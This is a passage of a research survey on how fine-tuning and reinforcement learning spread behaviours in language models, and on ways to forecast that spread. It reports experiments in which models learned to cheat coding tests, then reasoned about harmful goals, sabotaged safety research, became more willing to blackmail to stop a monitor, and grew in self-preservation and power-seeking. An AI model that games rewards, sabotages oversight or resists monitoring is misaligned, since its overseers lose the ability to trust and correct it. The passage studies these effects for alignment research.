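The order in which a model learns the same kinds of training examples can change their effect. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested it with a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as Python strings. When the two kinds of data were mixed, 22.3% of answers to general questions were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the mixture, and 25.0% with 90%. When the model was trained on the code first and then on 10,000 conversations, the rate was 0.41%. Insecure code made up about 38% of the examples in that case, so its share can't explain the difference, though the total amount of data may have differed. Without the Python prompt, the rate was below 0.4% in both cases.

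A forecaster who knew only the planned training examples would have missed this difference, because how a lesson spreads also depends on the training method and what the model learned before.

### How RL selects among existing behaviours

Unlike SFT, RL can strengthen only answers that the model already gives, so the average push from an answer *y* on the parameters depends on how likely that answer is:

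p(*y* | *c*) × (reward for *y* − average reward) × gradient of log p(*y* | *c*)

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in one answer out of 10,000, and an RL run samples 4,000 answers. The behaviour has about a one-in-three chance of appearing even once, so RL will usually fail to strengthen it, however high its reward.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues analysed what this implies for spillover in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They treat the model as a mixture of policies, each of which is a complete rule for answering in every context:

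p(*y* | *c*) = *w*₁π₁(*y* | *c*) + *w*₂π₂(*y* | *c*) + …

In their idealised case, RL can change only the weights *w*. Each weight is proportional to e raised to an adjustable number, and a gradient step changes that number by

step size × *w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − average reward)

where *r*ᵢ is the policy's average reward in the training contexts. How the policy behaves in other contexts doesn't enter the formula. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward dies out. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with the most weight gains on the others.

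Suppose a model follows one of three policies each time it is run. It follows a policy of being polite everywhere with 60% probability, polite only in the training context with 20%, and rude everywhere with 20%. RL then rewards politeness in the training context. By the time the rude policy has fallen to 1%, the generally polite policy has risen to 90% and the locally polite one has fallen to 9%. Updating by Bayes' rule would have kept the two polite policies at their original ratio of three to one. If the locally polite policy had started at 60% and the generally polite one at 20%, the same RL would have produced a model that was usually polite only in the training context.

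The researchers then built a real model of this kind. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, two ways of handling multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". In one, the model began with "I am Alice", answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. In the other, it began with "I am Bob" and did the reverse. After 1,500 examples, the model used each name about half the time.

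Next, they used RL to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The reward did not depend on names, yet the model now almost always answered as Alice. RL on questions labelled B had the opposite effect. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a conference version of the work, presents this as a case where training changes which policy the model expresses but not the policies themselves.

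The two contexts differed by a single letter, yet RL that improved performance in one destroyed it in the other. Any measure of question similarity would have predicted improvement in both. If the earlier SFT had taught the model to answer under both labels, the same RL could have improved both.

The pattern also appeared in larger models, including Gemma 3 27B, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. In another version, which used years as labels, RL on questions labelled 2025 and then on those labelled 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. If RL only selects among existing policies, it could not have raised accuracy for 2027, because every policy in the mixture refused questions with that label. These experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how often similar ones arise in ordinary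 training, because the researchers planted the policies.

### What reward hacking brings with it

In an experiment published in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used RL to train models on coding tasks whose tests could be passed by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research, although nobody had deliberately trained them to do so.

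*Conditional misalignment* describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to repair the models with safety training on chat-style prompts. The training removed the misalignment from chat-style tests, but much of it remained on some agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps. Selection among policies would explain this, because a model that behaves well only in chats gets as much reward in this training as one that behaves well everywhere. Inoculating the models during the original RL, with a prompt that presented hacking as acceptable, prevented most of the wider misalignment.

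Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made some of the tests incorrect in 103 programming problems, so that the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The system prompt hinted at these tricks. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. Their scores also rose on a measure of misalignment that averaged ten components, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a legal violation. The scores of models that never learned to hack did not rise.

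When the training prompt stated that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had not learned to hack. But Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this kind of prompt, known as inoculation, in a separate replication, so its effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

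The hacking itself can also spread to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to hack in RL also cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They cheated less often on harder problems from LeetCode, perhaps only because those problems were more difficult to cheat on.

RL on reasoning models also differs from most SFT experiments because the training text includes the model's reasoning. *Conditional misalignment* tested the effect of this by repeating its experiment on wrong trivia answers with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the inoculation prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers to general questions 18.4% of the time when another model had written the training answers without reasoning. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning, which often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. It was 6.3% when the reasoning was deleted and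 only its empty tags were left, so most of the reduction didn't depend on what the reasoning said.

### Rewarding good conduct

RL can also spread behaviour that developers want. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of the data in an RL run with realistic conversations on subjects such as health, law and engineering. The reward favoured traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of ordinary RL.

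The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and its average score was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a narrower experiment, a model trained with added conversations only about health did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

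Jagadeesh and colleagues also kept the original mix of conversations and changed only the reward, so that it favoured general helpfulness and instruction-following. Seven of ten representative evaluations had improved under the original reward, but none improved significantly under the new one. A forecast based only on the conversations would have been the same for both runs.

Some of the improvement may come from greater caution. The new model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when only questions that both models answered were counted. On 16 evaluations drawn from real user data, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

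The same training may also have changed how far a later lesson spread. The researchers fine-tuned both the model and a copy from before RL on bad medical advice. Average scores on two health tests fell by 0.26 for the model with the beneficial training and 0.33 for the earlier copy. On three broader alignment tests, they fell by 0.10 and 0.36. Both models therefore learned much of the bad medical behaviour, but it spread much less in the one with the beneficial training. The earlier copy had received no RL, so the protection could have come from extended RL of any kind, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

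### Links formed by earlier documents

Earlier training can change the effects of later training even when it hasn't visibly changed the model's behaviour. Hahm, Jin and colleagues created such cases in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026). They first trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 synthetic documents about an invented character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the duck style.

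After both stages, the models also encouraged users to let their friendships drift away. Another character was interested in quantum mechanics and planned to conquer humanity, and a third liked owls and acacia trees. Across the three characters and two models, the behaviour missing from the second stage appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions, but it never appeared after either stage alone.

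The persona account explains this easily. The documents make a character with both behaviours more plausible, and the later examples of one behaviour then count as evidence for that character. Fine-tuning on similar behaviours that the character lacked had little effect. When the second stage taught an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, only 10% of answers mentioned conquering humanity, and the rates in the other five comparisons were between 0% and 9%. However, the documents may have taught some of this selectivity directly. For example, the instructions for writing the owl documents stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

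A model can also connect traits described in separate documents. Hahm and colleagues added a second set of documents about a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning Qwen on the duck style alone then led it to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. No document described the duck style and whisky together, so a developer could not trace the behaviour to a single document.

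Training on documents may be better at creating new links than at breaking old ones. Before RL, Jose and Stastny trained some of their models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The models then described hacking favourably, even when challenged, and judged their own hacks more positively. But after they learned to hack, their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents. If the nine runs were randomly relabelled, every run in the document group would score above every run in the other group only once in 126 times.

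Part of the difference existed before RL, because the documents alone had made the models more willing to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. The models trained on documents still scored higher when that test was excluded. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. When they used documents to create a new association, between hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to hack adopted those views.

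### Accidental cues

Ordinary training data can also create unintended links. Murray, Qi and colleagues call one form of this *Chunky Post-Training* (2026). Developers assemble training data from many datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If a chunk has an unusual format or vocabulary, the model may treat that feature as a cue for the behaviour.

The training data for Tülu 3, an open model, included about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that rejected the false claim. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The error became rarer when the researchers trained new models with fewer of these questions, or with added examples that accepted true claims. The 250 questions were part of a larger dataset that taught the model to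 push back against users in other ways too, and the error also became rarer when they removed the rest of that dataset. The effect of the 250 questions depended on what else was in the training data.

Another cue was LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. In one Tülu 3 dataset, 23% of the questions used it, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. Answers in the LaTeX-heavy dataset often used sympy, a Python tool that the finished model could not run. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning made the model use sympy about 50% more often. The model sometimes invented sympy's output and became less accurate.

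A cue that changes one model's behaviour can have little effect on a model with different training. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in a format that Tülu 3 had seen in data-extraction tasks. Tülu 3's answers became about 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed.

After SFT, Tülu 3 was trained on preferred answers and then with RL. These stages strengthened some cue-driven habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. Murray and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting which habits would grow, though they suggest the preference data might provide clues.

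### Testing the model as well as the dataset

In the Ducky experiment, the second-stage dataset was the same whether or not the model had read the earlier documents. A predictor that uses only that dataset must give the same forecast in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. A predictor that uses the model could give different forecasts, because the earlier training changed the model's parameters.

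In the idealised mixture of Alice and Bob, the first-order rule correctly predicts, before any RL, that training on A will reduce accuracy on B. Let *w* be the probability of answering as Alice, which starts at 0.5. A small increase in the log-odds of Alice raises the log-probability of a correct answer under label A by 1 − *w* = 0.5 times that increase, and lowers the log-probability of a correct answer under label B by *w* = 0.5 times it. The inner product of the two gradients is therefore 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, and the negative sign means that training on A should reduce accuracy on B. This calculation leaves out every other parameter of the real model, and Barzdukas and colleagues did not report testing gradients as a predictor.

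Hahm and colleagues came closer to testing a forecast based on the model. Before the second stage, they used system prompts to ask Qwen for the behaviour they planned to train, such as the duck style, without mentioning the other behaviour. It still appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character. The same prompts never produced it in the original model, which had not been trained on the documents. A developer could therefore have discovered the link without fine-tuning, by prompting for the planned behaviour and checking whether others appeared.

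Adding a direction for the planned behaviour to the model's activations also made the model show the other behaviour, in 60% to 90% of answers at the best settings. This still happened after the researchers removed the part of the direction that overlapped with the other behaviour's direction. A developer who only compared the two directions, without running the model, could therefore have missed the link between the behaviours.

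These experiments show that a link can be detected before fine-tuning, but not how accurate forecasts based on such links would be, because the researchers had created all three links themselves and knew which behaviour to look for. In a stricter test, researchers would take several models with different training histories, without knowing those histories, and forecast how the same new dataset would affect each one before training them all on it.

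Questioning the model directly can be misleading. Jose and Stastny's models became more misaligned than the others after RL, even though they had expressed approval of reward hacking beforehand, which suggested that learning to hack would not make them misaligned. A test prompt can also fail to reveal a habit that depends on an accidental cue. Tülu 3 rejected true claims less often when Murray and colleagues placed other conversations before the question about an invention, even when those conversations contained rejections.

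## Cheap trials and forecasts by people and models

A developer can forecast how behaviour will spread without measuring gradients or activations. They can instruct the original model to show the behaviour that the planned training would teach, run the same training on another model, or ask a person or a language model what will happen. Hunter and colleagues tested ten such forecasts on the same set of fine-tunes.

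### The 24-trait experiment

The researchers used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They tried to strengthen each of 24 traits in up to four ways:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- in-context learning (ICL), which here means placing eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- SFT on 50 examples, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had mostly written
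- GRPO, with the judge's score for the trait as the reward and at most 1,200 sampled answers

The first two need no training. The base model doesn't take a system prompt, and the researchers did not try ICL on Nemotron.

After each successful attempt, they measured the change in the other traits. They then ranked the side effects of SFT across all pairs of traits and all models, and compared this ranking with each forecast's ranking.

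| Forecast | Spearman correlation with SFT spillover | Training the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same SFT on the other models | 0.71 | SFT on other models |
| ICL, base model | 0.67 | None |
| System prompt, same model | 0.58 | None |
| Drift | 0.58 | Up to 22 other SFT runs |
| GRPO for the same trait, same model | 0.42 | One RL run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 | None |
| Neutral fine-tuning | 0.34 | Three SFT runs |
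| Trait correlations in humans | 0.32 | None |
| The model's own prediction | about 0.24 | None |
| Symmetry | 0.18 | SFT on the other trait |
| ICL, instruction-tuned model | 0.16 | None |

For the side effects of GRPO, the same training on other models again gave the best forecast (0.63). But symmetry, which had nearly failed for SFT, came second (0.56), ahead of the system prompt (0.52).

### What each forecast adds to drift

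Drift gives the same forecast whichever trait the developer trains, but it predicted as well as a system prompt that names the trait. The two figures cover slightly different data, because only two of the models take a system prompt. Some of the other forecasts may therefore have succeeded mainly by predicting drift. For instance, prompting a model for spitefulness and prompting it for risk affinity might both make it less caring, only because both move it away from its default persona.

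A partial correlation can measure what a forecast adds. Let *f* be the forecast's correlation with spillover and *d* its correlation with drift. Then

correlation beyond drift = (*f* − 0.58*d*) / √[(1 − 0.58²)(1 − *d*²)]

For the system prompt, *f* is 0.58. The partial correlation would be 0.52 if the system prompt's forecasts correlated with drift at 0.3, but only 0.16 if they correlated at 0.9. Claude's forecasts would add nothing if they correlated with drift at 0.60, nor would those from human psychology at 0.55. Hunter and colleagues did not report these correlations, so it is unclear how much of these forecasts is specific to the trained trait.

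Running the same SFT on other models is the exception. Its *f* is 0.71, which makes the partial correlation at least 0.50 for any value of *d*, so this forecast must contain information that drift does not.

A separate analysis in the same study also found a pattern beyond drift. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions along which many traits rise and fall together. They included 19 of the traits and all four methods, and first subtracted the average side effects of each method, so drift could not produce the result. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation:

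- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking and sycophancy rose together.
- Agreeableness and care for the user rose as punitiveness fell.
- Honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics rose together.

All three factors appeared in every model, with a match across models of at least 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for the best 5% of matches in shuffled data. A forecaster could therefore try to predict three numbers instead of 19. However, the SFT runs alone supported only one or two factors, and self-preservation did not clearly belong to any of them.

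The researchers also found signs of drift in the activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and recorded how each fine-tune shifted its activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarity, and the direction they shared made up about half the length of each shift. Even after the researchers removed this direction, traits whose behaviours tended to move in opposite directions had activation shifts no more opposed than those of random pairs.

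### A system prompt as a trial run

A system prompt is the simplest trial because the developer only has to write an instruction and run the tests. It saves only the training, so it is most useful before an expensive run or for comparing many possible traits before creating any data.

The developer must also know which trait the data will teach. Hunter and colleagues knew because they had built each dataset around a trait. For the insecure code that caused emergent misalignment, a developer would probably have written "write code with security flaws" instead of describing a malicious assistant.

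A prompt that correctly predicts which traits will increase may still not predict which requests will bring them out. Hunter and colleagues averaged each trait over all its test questions, so their correlations don't measure how well a prompt predicts the trait on individual questions. In most of the models that Li and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on insecure code produced evil answers to different kinds of request than an evil system prompt did.

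### Examples in the prompt

With in-context learning (ICL), the developer doesn't have to name the trait, because the prompt can contain the training examples themselves. In the 24-trait experiment, ICL predicted spillover from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) well in the base model but hardly at all in Qwen3.5-9B, the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

Eight examples may be too few to overcome a strong default persona. In Qwen3.5-9B, ICL failed to move the intended trait by the required minimum in 6 of 24 attempts, against 2 of 24 in the base model. The side effects of the successful attempts may also have been too weak to measure well. Another possible reason is that much of Qwen3.5-9B's SFT spillover was drift towards its base version, and examples in a prompt do not undo earlier training. This can't be the whole explanation, because a system prompt also leaves the parameters unchanged,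 yet it was a much better forecast overall.

Research on facts shows more directly how the two kinds of learning differ. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. The information was about the invented celebrities from the original research on the reversal curse. The model then had to choose which of four names matched a description. It was right almost every time with the whole dataset in the prompt. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, it was almost never right, although random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. It always chose names that it had learned to produce after a description, regardless of the description in the question.

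The model can reason from a fact in its prompt when it answers, but in training it never had to produce these names after a description.

The gap was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built an artificial encyclopedia of 110 categories of animals and objects, with made-up words such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than chance on reversed facts from this encyclopedia, perhaps because related facts in the training data supported the same conclusion. When the only fact about a category in the training data was its parent category, ICL was hardly better than fine-tuning at inferring the category's other properties.

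The researchers also combined the two methods. They put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it draw inferences from them, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's accuracy improved and often exceeded that of in-context learning. A developer who wants a model to learn the consequences of a fact can therefore generate them through in-context learning and train on them directly, without relying on the model to generalise from the fact alone.

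These experiments are about knowledge, mainly in one model, and the made-up words may have made ICL harder. They still show that an ICL trial can predict spillover that fine-tuning won't produce.

For emergent misalignment, ICL may make the opposite error and predict too little spillover. Some researchers have found that emergent misalignment appears after SFT but not when they put the same kind of examples in the prompt, and have seen the same with some forms of subliminal learning. But Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported broad misalignment from narrow examples in the prompt. Differences in the number of examples or the strength of the model could explain the disagreement. If ICL predicts too much spillover for facts and too little for misalignment, a developer can't correct its forecasts by scaling them all up or down.

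### The same training on another model

Fine-tuning other models on the same 50 examples gave the best forecast of SFT spillover. Side effects were also correlated between models for the other methods, at 0.83 for system prompts, 0.63 for GRPO and 0.54 for ICL. A developer could therefore fine-tune a small model first and use the results to decide what to test in a large one.

The figure of 0.71 may be too optimistic for this purpose, because two of the three models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so some of the agreement is between closely related models. The researchers also had to give Nemotron three passes through the examples, because it hardly changed after one. A trial on a small model may therefore rank side effects reasonably well but get their sizes wrong.

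Another reason for the agreement may be the model that wrote the training examples. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from three other models, which had not been prompted to show any particular trait. Before training, they measured how each of those models differed from Llama on 29 traits. The correlation between these differences and the changes in the fine-tuned copies was 0.90 when Qwen3-8B had written the answers and 0.71 when GPT-4.1-mini had. With Nemotron's answers it was only 0.38, which was no better than chance. A developer who plans to train on another model's answers could therefore compare the two models' traits first to forecast drift.

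The correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because both the differences and the changes are measured from Llama's original scores. If the original score for one trait was measured too low, both would look too high for that trait, and this alone would produce a positive correlation.

Forecasts between models seem to work less well for emergent misalignment. Insecure code made only 2 of 12 open models misaligned in both of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, so a trial on most of those models would have given false reassurance about the others. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI and helped discover emergent misalignment, suggests a reason in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Weaker models may not recognise the insecure answers as malicious, because that requires noticing the flaw and understanding that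 the user did not ask for it and may be fooled. Evans adds that other narrow datasets do make weaker models misaligned, so trials on small models may work better when the training data is bad advice that is easy to recognise.

How well a model behaves before fine-tuning also isn't enough to predict whether it will behave well afterwards. Nadaf cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) with models pretrained on four different mixtures of data. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had been the least misaligned beforehand.

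### Harmless traits with harmful side effects

Forecasts can be used to find harmless-looking training that will strengthen a harmful trait. The table gives the largest such effects that Hunter and colleagues report for SFT, averaged over the three models. Each concerning trait rose in all three.

| Trained trait | Concerning trait | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
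| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

Drift probably accounts for part of these rises. It raised compliance in Qwen3.5-9B by 0.56, nearly as much as the 0.65 for risk affinity. Benign training also raised self-preservation more often than any other concerning trait, as one would expect if drift were involved. These effects are the largest among many and come from a single run per model, so repeating the experiment would probably produce smaller ones.

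For SFT, the correlation of 0.18 means that spillover from one trait to another is a poor guide to spillover in the opposite direction. A developer therefore can't reliably find the harmless traits that affect spitefulness when trained by training a model to be spiteful and seeing which harmless traits change.

Drift could hide a symmetric relationship between two traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Suppose that training on either trait also raised the other by 0.20. Training on sentience would then change care by −0.79, and training on care would change claims of sentience by +0.92. These results have opposite signs even though the effect apart from drift is the same in both directions. Subtracting drift before comparing them would test symmetry more fairly.

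### Forecasts from human personality

If fine-tuning selects a human-like character, as the persona account holds, traits that go together in people should also rise together in models. Hunter and colleagues wrote down the expected relationships in advance. For example, people who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on narcissism. Claude Opus 5.5 then gave each trait a profile on six dimensions of personality and calculated

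forecast for A→B = 0.8 × cosine of the two profiles × reliability of A × reliability of B

where the reliabilities are lower for traits with no clear human equivalent, such as claiming to be sentient.

The correlation with actual SFT spillover was 0.32, and 0.41 for the 58 cases with the strongest human evidence. The researchers say that 0.32 is roughly half of the predictable signal, because the models' own side effects correlate with each other at only 0.69. But this ratio exaggerates the share, because the variation in ranks explained is measured by the squares of the correlations. These are 0.10 and 0.48, so human psychology accounts for about a fifth of what the models have in common.

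The forecast worked well for effects on narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence but failed for effects on self-preservation, where the correlation was −0.14. It was also wrong about the direction of cooperation's effects. People who cooperate are usually agreeable and caring, but training on cooperation lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52. Other errors were unavoidable because the formula gives the same forecast whichever of two traits is trained. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

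Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is partly right but far from complete. Their main objection is that SFT and GRPO had different side effects even when they strengthened the same trait, which counts against a version of the account in which only the trait matters. But SFT trained on answers mostly written by Claude, while GRPO trained on the model's own answers, and these could have given different evidence about the assistant's character. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of such incidental cues.

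### Asking people

Evans says in the same interview that his team ran a small survey on emergent misalignment, asking people to predict the outcome of the insecure-code experiment without telling them it had been surprising. The respondents did not expect the result, and Evans knows of no earlier theory that predicted it.

This shows that people can miss an important case of spillover, but it is weak evidence of how well they forecast in general, because the team asked about a result that had already surprised them. Someone who correctly predicted the effects of every ordinary fine-tune could still have failed this question. A better test would have the same people predict the effects of many fine-tunes chosen in advance, including some that had no side effects.

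### Asking language models

Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a test of this broader kind. Claude could read the definitions, test questions and scoring instructions for all 24 traits, but none of the results. It had to predict how training on each trait would affect every other trait. The researchers repeated the test, telling Claude to make different assumptions, for example that training teaches only surface style, that it shifts the assistant's persona, or that side effects follow human psychology. Two versions let Claude use any method or its intuition.

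The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly did better than having none. Running one of the free versions three times gave correlations between 0.29 and 0.35, so most of the differences between the leading instructions could be chance. One of the best results came from telling Claude to assume that traits pass through the data as in subliminal learning, and that the effects are broad and nonspecific. That description also fits drift, which might explain why the assumption helped.

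Claude made one set of forecasts for all three models, so it could not predict differences between them. The models themselves might do better if they had some access to how their own parameters would respond to fine-tuning. The researchers asked each model whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. Some versions of the question showed five training examples instead of naming the trait. The correlation between the average answers and the actual effects was between 0.23 and 0.25.

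The models predicted just the direction of change correctly 60% of the time, and Claude did so 64% of the time. These figures mean little without the accuracy of always guessing the same direction. Claude's slightly higher accuracy does suggest that the models had no useful private knowledge of their own training. But Claude is much more capable than these models, so its general reasoning could have outweighed any advantage they had. Asking Qwen and Nemotron to forecast each other as well as themselves would separate the two explanations.

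### Training a model to forecast its own fine-tuning

Self-prediction might improve if researchers trained a model on the results of many earlier fine-tunes. One project tried this by teaching a model to correct its own ICL. Each training step worked as follows:

1. Choose two subjects, such as career advice and financial advice.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad career advice and ask it how much to invest. It might answer, "Go all-in on the stock market."
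3. Put some of the bad career advice in the original model's prompt and ask it the same question. It might refuse to give unethical advice.
4. Train the original model to give the fine-tuned copy's answer instead.

After training on enough such pairs, the model should be able to read examples from a new dataset and answer as if it had been fine-tuned on them. The researchers split 100 subjects in half. They trained the forecasting model on the 2,500 pairs that combined 50 training subjects with 50 test subjects, and evaluated it on the pairs in which at least one subject was new in its role. A judge scored how evil the predicted and actual answers were.

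The method worked for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Its forecasts had smaller errors than those from untrained ICL and from two baselines made by shuffling the real answers. One of these baselines is similar to a drift forecast, because it uses answers on the right test subject from copies trained on random subjects. Beating this baseline shows that the model had learned something about the effects of particular training data. The 24-trait experiment did not include this comparison.

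A model with 0.5 billion parameters failed to beat the drift-like baseline, but there was almost nothing to predict, because its fine-tuned copies' answers depended on the test subject and hardly at all on the training subject.

Bad advice is also a fairly easy case, because anyone who has seen emergent misalignment in a few subjects can guess that it will appear in others. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, using preferences that had no obvious connection, and again had some success. Many of these effects could still be guessed. For instance, a model trained to say that its dream job was to be an artist also said that it handled stress through creative activities.

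A harder example used former German place names. A model fine-tuned to answer with names such as Danzig said that Poland suffered most from aggression and Germany behaved most aggressively. A model without the special training that saw the examples in its prompt named Ukraine and Russia. The forecasting model named Belgium and Montenegro, so the special training had changed its forecast without making it correct.

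The researchers wanted to test the method on results that people would not predict, including several from the work on outdated bird names. They could not reproduce those results in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the method can predict surprising results, which are the ones developers most need it for.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their own acquiescence, the tendency to agree with what they are asked. Their predictions became much more accurate, but the training also changed how much they agreed. A forecast could then be right about the old behaviour and wrong about the new one. Forecasts of fine-tuning could have the same problem, because a model trained to make them no longer has the parameters of the original model whose fine-tuning it learned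 to predict. A developer should keep the forecasting model separate from the original and use its forecasts for the original.

### Forecasts of loss and of unchanged models

Research on forecasting training runs often has a goal other than predicting how a model will behave in new contexts. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of a training run's loss or reward curve, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where repeating the last value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on loss curves, slightly above the best conventional method at 0.62. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

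A developer can use a good forecast of the loss to predict how well the model will learn its training data, but not how it will behave in other contexts.

Other forecasts concern a model that doesn't change. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters to read one answer from a reasoning model, including its reasoning, and predict how often the model would repeat the answer and how the answer would change if parts of the question were missing. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and they worked best when they started from a copy of the model they were predicting. This supports training forecasters on recorded outcomes instead of asking a general-purpose model. But a forecaster of spillover needs a new fine-tune for each outcome, not just another answer from the same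 model.
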